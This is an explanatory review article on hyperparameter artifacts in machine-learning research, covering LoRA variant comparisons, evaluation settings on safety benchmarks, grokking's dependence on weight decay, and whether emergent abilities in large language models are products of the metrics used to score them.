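# Hyperparameter artifacts mistaken for findings in interpretability and alignment experiments

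## What makes a result a hyperparameter artifact?

A hyperparameter is a setting that an experimenter chooses before training or analyzing a neural network, unlike a weight, which is a number the network learns. A hyperparameter artifact is a result that researchers credit to the model, method or data under study when it really comes from an incidental choice of setting or metric. The problem exists across machine learning, but it matters especially in interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, and in alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Results from both fields inform judgments about whether a model is safe, and many of these results come from only a few training runs.

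### The settings behind an experiment

Training starts from random weights, or from the weights of a network that someone trained earlier. The network produces outputs for some examples, a formula called the loss gives a number for how wrong they are, and a procedure called an optimizer moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, each step is

θ_new = θ − η g(θ)

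where θ stands for all the weights, g(θ) is the slope of the loss at those weights, and η is the learning rate, the size of each update. If the learning rate is too large, the steps overshoot and training becomes unstable. If it is too small, the network learns slowly or settles in a poor solution. What counts as too large depends on how sharply the loss curves: Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, rely on the classical result that the best learning rate is roughly proportional to one divided by the steepest curvature. Methods that start from different weights can therefore need different learning rates, and a comparison at one shared rate may simply favor the method that the rate happens to suit.

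Batch size is the number of examples used for each update, and an epoch is one full pass over the training data. Regularization is any pressure during training toward simpler or smaller solutions. Its most common form, weight decay, shrinks the weights a little at every step. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. For example, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) trained a tiny language model of 11,856 weights on arithmetic with a learning rate of 0.003, batches of 16, a weight decay of 0.01 and up to 1,500 epochs. A sweep is a set of runs that varies one or more of these settings over a range.

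Experiments on large language models usually start from a finished model and train it further, which is called fine-tuning. In full fine-tuning all the weights may change. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the addition can change W₀. In GPT-3, where d and k can both be 12,288, a full matrix has about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 1 have 24,576 together. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. The constant α scales the addition, and Hu and colleagues note that with the Adam optimizer, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate.

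LoRA's rank limits its capacity. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that low-rank runs matched full fine-tuning up to a point that depended on the rank, then fell behind. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning.

Researchers also make choices after training ends, when they pick a metric to score the model's outputs and often a threshold for turning the score into a verdict. Ootani, for example, counted a run as having grokked, meaning that it generalized long after fitting its training data, once its accuracy on unseen examples reached 70%. Scoring a multiple-choice test involves a less visible choice. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes how some evaluators let the model write an answer and extract a label from the text, while others compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed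 options. Both practices are common, but they measure different things.

### An artifact depends on the scope of the claim

A finding is best read as a claim about a range of settings, and it is an artifact if it holds only at the setting the experimenters ran. For example, when a paper reports that fine-tuning on certain data makes a model behave badly, most readers assume this holds for any sensible way of fine-tuning on that data, though the evidence may come from one learning rate, one rank and three seeds. If the effect disappears at other sensible settings, the result is an artifact under that broad claim, but the same measurement can still support a claim limited to the settings tested.

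The range of settings has to be reasonable, because a high enough learning rate or weight decay stops a network from learning anything, and any effect then disappears. Li and colleagues used a fairly strict rule for their own tests. They fixed the list of settings in advance and included only those that a benchmark, an evaluation package or closely related research already used. This works where there is established practice. For a new kind of experiment there may be none, and a fair minimum is then that the network still learns its training task at the settings tested.

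Running an experiment again across a reasonable range can end in four ways:

- The effect vanishes. Lee and colleagues found that nine published improvements on LoRA had almost no advantage over the plain version once every method had a well-tuned learning rate.
- The effect is real but conditional, meaning that it appears in only part of the range. Ootani's network grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% at a decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0.
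- The effect survives. Ootani moved the 70% accuracy threshold to 60% and 80%, and grokking still became much more common at a decay of 0.1 and disappeared at 1.0.
- A reported absence, or a verdict of "artifact", turns out to come from a poor setting. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their full fine-tuning learning rate when they switch to LoRA, and then conclude that LoRA works poorly.

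Because of the last case, critics have a burden of proof too. In Ootani's experiments, none of ten runs learned one task. This looked like a hard limit on what the network could do, but it went away with more weight decay. Someone who reports that an effect disappears at a different learning rate likewise needs to show that training still worked at that rate.

The cause is unusually clear for LoRA variants, whose inventors had reported large gains, in one case 37.2% on commonsense reasoning. Lee and colleagues surveyed 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate and only one tuned learning rate, batch size and rank together. They then varied the learning rate over three orders of magnitude for plain LoRA and nine variants. On mathematics problems with a small Qwen model, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each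 other, though the learning rates that produced them differed by up to a factor of ten. Across all models and tasks, the differences stayed within 1–2%.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that at a very low learning rate one variant, LoRA-GA, beat plain LoRA by 64.06 to 52.82 on grade-school mathematics. Its first updates use gradients about 100 times larger, which makes up for a learning rate that is too small. The result supports the narrower claim that LoRA-GA learns more at low learning rates. Showing that it is a better method would require evidence from the rest of the learning-rate range, where plain LoRA reached a higher peak than most of the variants.

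### What can happen, what normally happens, and why

An existence claim says that something can happen, and one genuine case is enough to establish it. If a single network generalizes long after memorizing its training data, then grokking is possible, and failed runs at other settings do not change that. Li and colleagues make a claim of this kind about model rankings. They compared three mid-sized models on five alignment-related benchmarks and found that on each one, the choice of prompt, decoding and scoring could reverse which of two models did better. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, all six orderings of the three models appeared. They explicitly decline to estimate how common such reversals are in the field, and an existence claim does not require that estimate.

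A claim that something normally happens requires measuring how often it happens across many seeds and a reasonable range of settings. A claim about why it happens also requires a comparison in which only the proposed cause changes, at settings that are fair to both conditions. Much of the trouble starts when people cite a demonstration that something can happen as if it showed that it normally happens or why it happens.

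An existence claim can survive any number of failed runs, but a bad metric can still undermine it, because the one positive case may not be genuine. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis found meaningful brain activity in a dead fish. The paper gives BERT, a language model, completely random weights and trains a simple classifier on its internal activity to predict whether a film review is positive. The classifier does better than chance, but its score cannot be evidence that the network has learned about sentiment, because a random network has learned nothing. Repeating the test with more seeds would only reinforce the wrong conclusion.

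### How ordinary choices produce false findings

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) described an earlier version of this problem, and called the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analyzing data "researcher degrees of freedom". They simulated experiments with no real effect, using a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time. Then they allowed four common kinds of flexibility: choosing between two outcome measures, adding ten more observations per group if the first twenty showed nothing, controlling for gender or not, and dropping one of three conditions or not. Each choice alone raised the false-positive rate to between 7.7% and 12.6%, and all four together raised it to 60.7%. They also ran a real experiment whose analysis gave the false result that listening to a Beatles song made students almost a year and a half younger.

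This can happen in good faith. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, point out that even a researcher who runs only one analysis has the problem if different data would have led to a different, equally reasonable analysis. Similarly, a researcher training a network may adjust the learning rate until the experiment "works", and in a study of some strange behavior, "works" can easily come to mean that the behavior showed up.

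Each additional decision multiplies the number of possible analysis paths. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) identified nine decisions in one published study's analysis and ran all 3,072 combinations of plausible options. Six of them reproduced the original findings. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the corresponding decisions for AI experiments, including prompt, model, decoding, retries and metric, and notes that many have no principled default.

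Cooper, Lu and colleagues showed in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) that even a careful search over settings doesn't rule out artifacts, since someone has to choose what to search. They first repeated a well-known comparison of optimizers on an image-recognition task, trying many learning rates but leaving Adam's other settings at their defaults. Simpler optimizers such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) performed better than Adam. When they also tuned ε, a small constant in Adam's update formula that most people never tune, the advantage disappeared. The confidence intervals looked convincing both times because they account for randomness within a search, but not for the choice of search range.

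Cooper and colleagues call this hyperparameter deception, and they define its absence with a thought experiment. Imagine a demon that wants to mislead a researcher and can run any searches it likes within a compute budget t. Write ◇ₜ for "the demon can bring it about within budget t". A procedure for drawing conclusions is safe if, for every claim p,

not (◇ₜ [researcher concludes p] and ◇ₜ [researcher concludes not-p])

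A cautious researcher can meet this condition by concluding p only when no search within the budget would have led to not-p, but will then often conclude nothing. When the team applied a relaxed version to 200 runs of each optimizer, SGD did not beat Adam in about 79% of resampled comparisons. This was enough to draw a conclusion with a 75% agreement threshold, but not with an 80% threshold.

That last test used values of ε from 10¹⁰ to 10¹², while the usual default is 10⁻⁸. Adam's distinctive feature is that it adjusts the step size separately for each weight. An ε that large swamps the adjustment, so Adam behaves almost exactly like SGD with momentum. One could fairly argue that the wider search was no longer a meaningful test of Adam. Whether the first result was an artifact then depends on whether its claim was about Adam as people use it or about everything the formula allows.

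### Why the risk is high in this field

Training is expensive, so many studies of large models report only one or a few runs per condition. Ootani's results suggest that so few runs can be poor evidence near a sharp transition. Changing only the number of processor threads, which affects only rounding errors, changed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, although the total number of successes barely changed (74 versus 81). *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), on training AI agents, reports that its own most distinctive claim failed to replicate. It also found that, given the run-to-run variation it measured, whether a single-run comparison shows a gain or a loss is close to chance for improvements of the size typically published in the field. It is unclear how far either result applies to other kinds of training.

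Consistent results across settings can partly make up for running only one seed per setting. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) used one seed for each of 16 configurations and argues that a lucky seed cannot explain a large drop in safety scores that appears in all of them. This seems right for the main effect, but one seed per configuration would be a weak basis for saying which configuration is worst.

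Small samples are especially unreliable when the behavior is rare. If a training recipe produces some unwanted behavior in one run out of five, none of three runs will show it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The researcher may then report that the behavior is absent, or keep adjusting the recipe until it appears and report that result, and either report could mislead readers.

Finally, studies of new behaviors often need new metrics, with thresholds that nobody else has tried. Even on established tests, scores can depend heavily on the software used. Li and colleagues ran one model through three widely used evaluation packages at nominally the same settings, and its scores differed by up to 21.7 percentage points on a test of truthfulness and 22.7 on a test of social bias, partly because the packages scored different things under the same name. Outside checks would catch some of these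 problems, but *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that independent replications are uncommon in AI and that researchers have little incentive to try to break published results.

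## Is grokking a product of weight decay?

Grokking first appeared in small networks learning modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division, so that 60 + 50 equals 13 modulo 97. The best-known result in those experiments came from training without weight decay, yet many later papers treat weight decay as the cause of grokking. If they are right, grokking mostly reflects one training setting and reveals little about networks in general.

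### The original experiments

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a random part of the full table of an operation such as addition or division modulo 97, then tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 lies between 4 and 6. The network was a small transformer with two layers and about 400,000 weights.

In the most famous run, the network trained on half of the division table and fitted that half almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a harder operation, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With plenty of data,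 training and held-out accuracy tended to rise together.

Most experiments in the paper used a weight decay of 1, but according to an appendix, the famous run used none and trained for ten times the usual number of steps, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. In a separate comparison, the network needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most of the other changes the team tried. The original evidence, then, is that weight decay helps a great deal but is not required for grokking. Some later accounts get this wrong. For example, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) states that weight decay "proved essential" in these experiments.

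Anyone who had stopped the well-known run at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorize. This is why grokking attracted safety researchers, who worry about abilities that appear without warning. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) called understanding the transition "vital for AI safety and alignment".

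The most detailed look inside such a network comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, with a weight decay of 1, and worked out the algorithm it had learned. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. It then scores every possible answer c by a sum of terms

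cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/113

for five values of k. Each term is largest when c is the right answer, and for wrong answers the five terms tend to cancel.

The researchers knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could test how well it did at earlier stages of training with only those frequencies, or without them. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training examples. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the general algorithm took shape while the loss on unseen examples stayed flat. That loss then dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorized solution faded. Most of the internal change was therefore gradual and came before the visible jump.

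### How weight decay can cause the delay

Nanda and colleagues give one version of the standard explanation, and Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, give another. Both rely on the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared weights and measures their overall size. Roughly, the process goes like this:

1. The network memorizes its training examples, because this is the quickest way to lower the loss. The weight norm rises.
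2. The training loss is now close to zero, and so is its slope. Many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and the loss hardly favors any of them.
3. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, and is now the main thing changing them.
4. Memorizing takes more weight the more examples there are, while a general rule takes the same amount for any number of examples. With enough data the general rule is cheaper, so the pressure toward small weights slowly favors it.
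5. Accuracy on unseen examples rises once the general rule outweighs what remains of the memorized solution.

Liu and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose the norm is w₀ after memorization, solutions that generalize lie near a smaller norm w_c, and the weight decay is γ. If only weight decay moves the weights, then

w(t) ≈ w₀ e^(−γt), so the delay is t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

With less weight decay, the network takes longer to generalize after fitting the training data, and with none it never does. Liu and colleagues found that this delay was inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude in Nanda's setup. They could also nearly eliminate the delay by starting with smaller weights and holding the weight norm constant.

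The formula also suggests why grokking is rare in practice. Standard starting weights are usually small enough that the network doesn't have to shrink them before it generalizes. To get grokking on handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues had to enlarge the starting weights and cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000. Theorists often do something similar. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) tests its theory on a network with starting weights five times the usual size, using a single seed.

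Too much weight decay drives the weights toward zero, so the network learns nothing. The share of runs that generalize within a fixed time should therefore rise with weight decay and then fall. Ootani calls this inverted U the Omnigrok signature, but the U in *Omnigrok* is the curve of loss on unseen examples against weight norm.

### Nanda's runs at other strengths

Nanda and colleagues state in an appendix that regularization is necessary for grokking. For weight decay, the evidence they show is one seed of a "typical" run without it. The network didn't grok and showed no sign of forming the general algorithm.

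This evidence is weaker than it looks. The team's main experiments lasted 40,000 epochs of one update each. If the zero-decay run was equally long, it ended well before the famous run by Power and colleagues began to generalize. The two setups differ in other ways, so a longer run might also have failed to generalize, but a short run can't show whether weight decay is necessary for grokking or only speeds it up.

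In the same appendix, the grokking times for weight decays of 0.3 and 3.0 have probably been swapped. Both the text and a figure caption say that less weight decay leads to slower grokking, but the text then gives about 3,000 epochs at 0.3, 5,000–10,000 at 1.0 and 20,000 at 3.0, which is the opposite. If the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, as Liu and colleagues found in this setup, then 5,000–10,000 epochs at 1.0 implies about 17,000–33,000 at 0.3 and 1,700–3,300 at 3.0. Only the swapped numbers fit these ranges.

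Nanda and colleagues also replaced weight decay with other kinds of regularization, using three seeds each. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, produced grokking in all three runs at two of three strengths. An L1 penalty, which pushes many individual weights to exactly zero, did not produce grokking in any run.

### The 2026 sweeps

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. Their sweep for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers, used three seeds per setting and up to 400,000 steps. The last column here is the product of the first and third.

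| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean delay in steps | Decay × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 (did not memorize) | – | – |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 (did not memorize) | – | – |

The last column is nearly constant, as the formula predicts. At a decay of 0.00001, the same pattern would give a delay of around 2.2 million steps, more than five times what the researchers allowed. These runs may therefore have stopped too early, although the researchers conclude that too little weight decay prevents generalization. The failures at the top of the range are different because those networks did not even fit their training data.

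*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) varies learning rate and weight decay much more finely, testing 7,560 combinations on a small network. Some combinations led to grokking, some only to memorization, and some to no learning at all. In others, the network fitted the training data but later lost that fit. Every run used the same model seed, so the results don't show how much the boundaries of the grokking region vary from seed to seed.

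Ootani's study has more seeds but measures something slightly different. Ootani trained a tiny network on 80 of the 100 possible sums of two digits modulo 10, and the success rates given earlier follow the inverted U. The paper says each setting had ten seeds, but ten seeds cannot produce the 27% success rate it reports at a decay of 0.01. That rate may come from the thread-count experiment, where 81 out of 300 runs succeeded at the same decay. With ten seeds, the uncertainty is roughly ±15–30 percentage points, but the rise to 90% and the fall to zero are too large to be noise.

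A bigger problem is that these networks hardly showed a delay. Ootani's 70% threshold doesn't require a delay, and training accuracy was ahead by only a few tenths during the transition, with no long period of memorization. Nanda and colleagues would not call this grokking. The rates are good evidence that weight decay affects whether a small network generalizes, but weaker evidence about why it does so late.

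Ootani's work is most useful as a warning about individual runs. Changing the number of processor threads was not the only thing that flipped outcomes: 19 of 100 seeds flipped between an ordinary processor and a graphics processor, while the totals were almost identical (86 and 85 successes). Three dramatic findings from early in the project also failed to hold up:

- The apparent hard limit mentioned earlier went away with more data as well as with more weight decay.
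- Changing the number of threads seemed to cut the success rate from 95% to 55%. With the same seeds in both conditions, the difference went away.
- Running on a graphics processor seemed to cut it from 95% to 45%. This also went away with paired seeds.

The paper attributes all three to seeds, which fits the second and third. But the first was already based on ten seeds and failed only when the settings changed, so it was a hyperparameter artifact. Running more seeds at the original settings would have made it look more convincing.

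### Do transformers grok more slowly?

Manir and Rupa also compared architectures, and their results show how hard a fair comparison is. They first estimated that a transformer took 2.18 times as long to grok as an MLP, but later attributed that ratio to poor transformer settings. With standard settings for each network and five seeds, the ratio fell to 1.11. When they gave each network the best weight decay from its own sweep, the ratio rose to 1.90. They call this last number definitive and conclude that most of the apparent gap came from the optimizer and regularization.

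The numbers don't really support this conclusion, since the final ratio is close to the first one. The paper's explanation for the last change, that the ratio of 1.11 was too low because the transformer had a poor weight decay, is also doubtful. The transformer's average delay was 50,800 steps at both the old decay and the supposedly better one. The ratio rose only because the MLP's delay fell from 45,600 steps to 26,800. The transformer's new decay was chosen from a three-seed sweep, where its delay averaged 24,000 steps, but this advantage disappeared with five seeds.

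The transformer runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38,745 steps. The final difference between the two architectures is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The comparison didn't isolate architecture either, because the transformer used AdamW (a version of Adam with separate weight decay) and the MLP used SGD. It does show that ordinary choices of settings can move the ratio between about 1.1 and 2.2.

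The same paper contains a clearer artifact. Its summary reports that four-layer MLPs consistently fail to grok, and that greater depth therefore requires extra stabilizing components. All five runs behind this claim used a weight decay of 0.002, and none fitted its training data. In the architecture comparison, a wider four-layer MLP with a quarter of that weight decay and a higher learning rate grokked in all five runs without stabilizing components. The finding about depth therefore holds only at the first experiment's settings.

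### Does weight decay control the timing?

Sweeps show that the grokking delay varies with weight decay, but a direct intervention is better evidence about the cause. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained small networks on modular addition with 12–16 seeds. Without intervention, the networks grokked when their weight norm fell to a particular value, which varied by only 1–2% when the amount of training data changed. This value looks like a threshold that a network has to cross.

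The researchers then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of that value. The networks grokked at every norm tested near it, including higher ones, so there was no threshold. The time they took was proportional to e^(7.5ρ), so a norm 10% higher roughly doubled it. In an experiment with a fixed number of steps, a high norm would therefore seem to prevent grokking when it only delays it. The relation changed in networks with layer normalization, which rescales internal activity and makes the overall size of the weights matter less. Most large language models use some form of normalization, so the formula may not apply to them.

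In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) restarted each of 70 training runs, across three tasks, from many points along the plateau before generalization. They briefly raised or lowered weight decay and then restored it, producing 239,260 variants. Early in the plateau, these changes shifted the time of generalization in no consistent order. Later, stronger increases reliably made generalization come earlier and stronger decreases made it come later. This ordering appeared while accuracy on unseen examples was still at chance.

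This is probably the best evidence that weight decay controls the timing of grokking and that something real changes inside the network before the jump. It doesn't show how common grokking is, because the researchers selected runs with a clear plateau.

### Grokking without weight decay

Other experiments besides the famous run of Power and colleagues have shown grokking without weight decay. Liu and colleagues trained a network without it to predict a property of molecules, using starting weights three times the normal size. The loss on unseen molecules dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps. Clauw and colleagues also saw abrupt generalization at zero decay on modular addition, with starting weights eight times the normal size. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) reviews the competing theories and describes a further case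 from Kumar and colleagues (2024), who used plain gradient descent. In their account, the network first fits the data using features close to its random initial ones and only later learns features suited to the task, which doesn't require the weight norm to shrink.

Other kinds of regularization can take the place of weight decay. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, produced grokking on modular addition with an L1 penalty, and with a penalty that favors low-rank weight matrices. They proved that, under certain conditions, the delay scales as

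1 / (learning rate × regularization strength)

whenever the regularizer favors solutions that generalize. In their L1 runs the ordinary weight norm grew while the network generalized, so a falling norm cannot be what grokking consists of.

This contradicts the earlier finding that L1 never leads to grokking. The likely reason is that the earlier experiments used too strong a penalty. Nanda and colleagues tried L1 strengths of 1, 10 and 100, while Notsawo and colleagues stress that the penalty has to be small. The architectures also differed, so the explanation is not certain.

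Some failures to grok without weight decay are numerical. A network's last step is usually the softmax, a function that turns its scores into probabilities. Without regularization, the scores can keep growing until rounding errors wipe out the learning signal. Ootani reports that Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed that this failure prevents grokking and that a more stable function fixes it. A run that fails this way is not evidence that grokking needs weight decay, because rounding errors stopped the training. Some network designs also omit weight decay on purpose. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) studies one that keeps internal activity at a fixed size and groks faster.

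Grokking may still require regularization of some kind. Training often favors simple solutions even without an added penalty, an effect called implicit regularization, and Liu et al. and Nanda et al. both suspect that this explains grokking without weight decay. Their explanation is reasonable but hard to test, since almost any run that generalizes could count as implicitly regularized.

### When the accuracy curve misleads

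Some apparent grokking comes from how researchers score the network. Suppose the errors on training and unseen examples both start at 1 and decay exponentially, at a rate of 10 for the training examples and 1 for the unseen ones. If an answer counts as correct once its error is below 0.01, the network reaches perfect accuracy on the training examples at time 0.46 and on the unseen ones at time 4.6. A plot of accuracy shows a long delay and then a sudden jump on the unseen examples, but on a logarithmic scale both errors fall in straight lines, with no change in slope at the jump.

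The late change can also be real without being generalization. Notsawo and colleagues trained a model with large starting weights and weight decay to recover a list of mostly zero values from a small number of measurements. Long after the model had fitted the data, its error dropped abruptly because the weights had shrunk, but it settled on a wrong answer. The error dropped the same way with too few measurements to recover the right answer. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding", a phrase from work by Levi and colleagues (2024) on linear classifiers. The choice of test examples can also matter. Leon describes a linear classifier, studied by Das and colleagues (2026), that seems to grok only when many test examples lie close to the boundary between the two classes.

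The original modular-arithmetic results don't depend on a threshold in this way. In the famous run, the loss on unseen examples, a continuous measure, rose until about step 100,000 and then fell. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied learned an algorithm that gives the right answer on the whole table.

### A conditional result, and its bearing on large models

The delay in grokking is real, but it appears only with limited data and a suitable combination of starting weights, learning rate and regularization. In the most common setup, weight decay largely determines how long the delay lasts, but grokking can occur without it. Clauw and colleagues suggest that grokking "may result from improper hyperparameter tuning". This is partly right, since more data or smaller starting weights often remove the delay. But a network that grokked still went through a late change from memorizing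 to generalizing, even if better tuning would have avoided it.

It is much less clear how much this matters for large language models. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on five-digit addition with fresh examples at every step, it improved in sudden jumps, but performance on training and unseen examples rose together. The network grokked when they restricted it to 700 examples. Pretraining on huge amounts of text is probably closer to training on fresh examples. As of 2022, Liu and colleagues had seen no clear grokking in large language models. They suggested that pretraining might make later grokking less likely because the model no longer has to learn its internal representations from scratch. Fine-tuning for many epochs on a small dataset looks more like the conditions for grokking. Ootani's network had some pretraining and its delay was short, but with only 12,000 weights it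 is a poor guide to large models.

Grokking still shows that a network can change in important ways while its test score stays flat. This is a good reason to look inside models as well as testing them, but we can't infer from it how often large models change like this, or whether a dangerous ability would appear in this way. Looking inside may not provide much warning either. Nanda and colleagues tracked the hidden progress using frequencies they had identified in the finished network, and they acknowledge having no general way to predict when the test score will jump.

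## Do abilities appear suddenly, or does the metric make them look sudden?

Grokking is a sudden change during a single training run. A better-known claim is that some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph, performance stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rises well above chance.

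Arithmetic is the standard example of an ability that seems to appear suddenly. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) found that a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80% (as reported in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Wei and colleagues collected dozens of other examples from several families of models.

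A developer predicting what the next model can do can only test existing models. If abilities appear without warning, a dangerous one could be missing from all of them. Wei and colleagues give an example of how such a forecast can go wrong. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same kind of design and 540 billion weights, about three times as many as GPT-3.

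### How an all-or-nothing score produces a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common metric called exact match counts an answer as right only if every token is right. Suppose the average loss per token falls smoothly as the number of weights N grows, as studies of scaling generally find:

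loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with α < 0

Here c and α are constants. The chance p that a given token is right is then e^(−loss). If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting all L tokens right is

exact match = p^L

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent and use this as an approximation. For an answer of ten tokens, it gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Exact match | Expected right answers out of 100 | Average wrong tokens per answer |
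|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 90 | 0.1 |

Exact match gains about 11 percentage points when p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and 49 points when p rises half as much, from 0.8 to 0.95. The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the increase in p across both ranges.

A small test hides early progress. At p = 0.5, the model gets one answer in 1,024 completely right, so the chance that it gets none right on a 100-item test is (1023/1024)^100, or about 91%. Researchers would usually record a score of zero for a model that gets half its tokens right. They would need about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

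These two effects alone don't produce a sudden jump. Suppose the loss per token halves each time the model becomes ten times larger. Starting from p = 0.5, exact match rises from 0.1% to 3%, 18%, 42% and 65% as the model grows 10,000-fold, which is fairly gradual. The climb looks sudden when researchers have tested only a few sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to four GPT-3 models, and the largest, with 175 billion weights, was 26 times the size of the next one.

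### What the experiments showed

Schaeffer and colleagues asked the GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When scored by exact match, the models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly if answers were four or five digits long. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, remove or change to correct the answer, and performance improved gradually with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. Because only the scoring changed between the two metrics, this is strong evidence that exact match made the improvement look sudden on these tasks.

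The team also looked at published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. In a hand-labeled list of emergent abilities, over 92% appeared under two metrics. One is exact match. The other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and none otherwise. A model's probability for the right option can therefore rise steadily without affecting its score until that option overtakes the others.

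The 92% figure is less informative than it seems because it depends on how often BIG-Bench uses these two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on LaMDA, a family of Google models. LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

The researchers also warn that some jumps could be due to chance, since there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family in which to look for one. They estimate about a million combinations, but the figures they give multiply to only 88,000, which is still enough for the warning to apply.

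Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose in networks that process images. In one example, the average error in reconstructing photographs fell smoothly as networks got larger. But when they counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that a metric created any particular jump in a language model.

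The paper concludes that some claimed emergent abilities seem to be mirages, but that large language models may still have real ones. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, went further and suggested that the finding might end the worry about unpredictable abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists disagreed.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers fell in small models even while their ordinary scores stayed near chance. But they thought the metric could not be the full explanation, partly because jumps also appear on many multiple-choice tests, which don't require long, exact answers. Schaeffer's work on LaMDA addresses this point, but later researchers questioned its use of the Brier score.

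### Does the jump survive a smoother metric?

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues looked for jumps at a particular pretraining loss instead of a particular model size. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in its training text. It is probably a better guide to progress than size alone. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored near chance.

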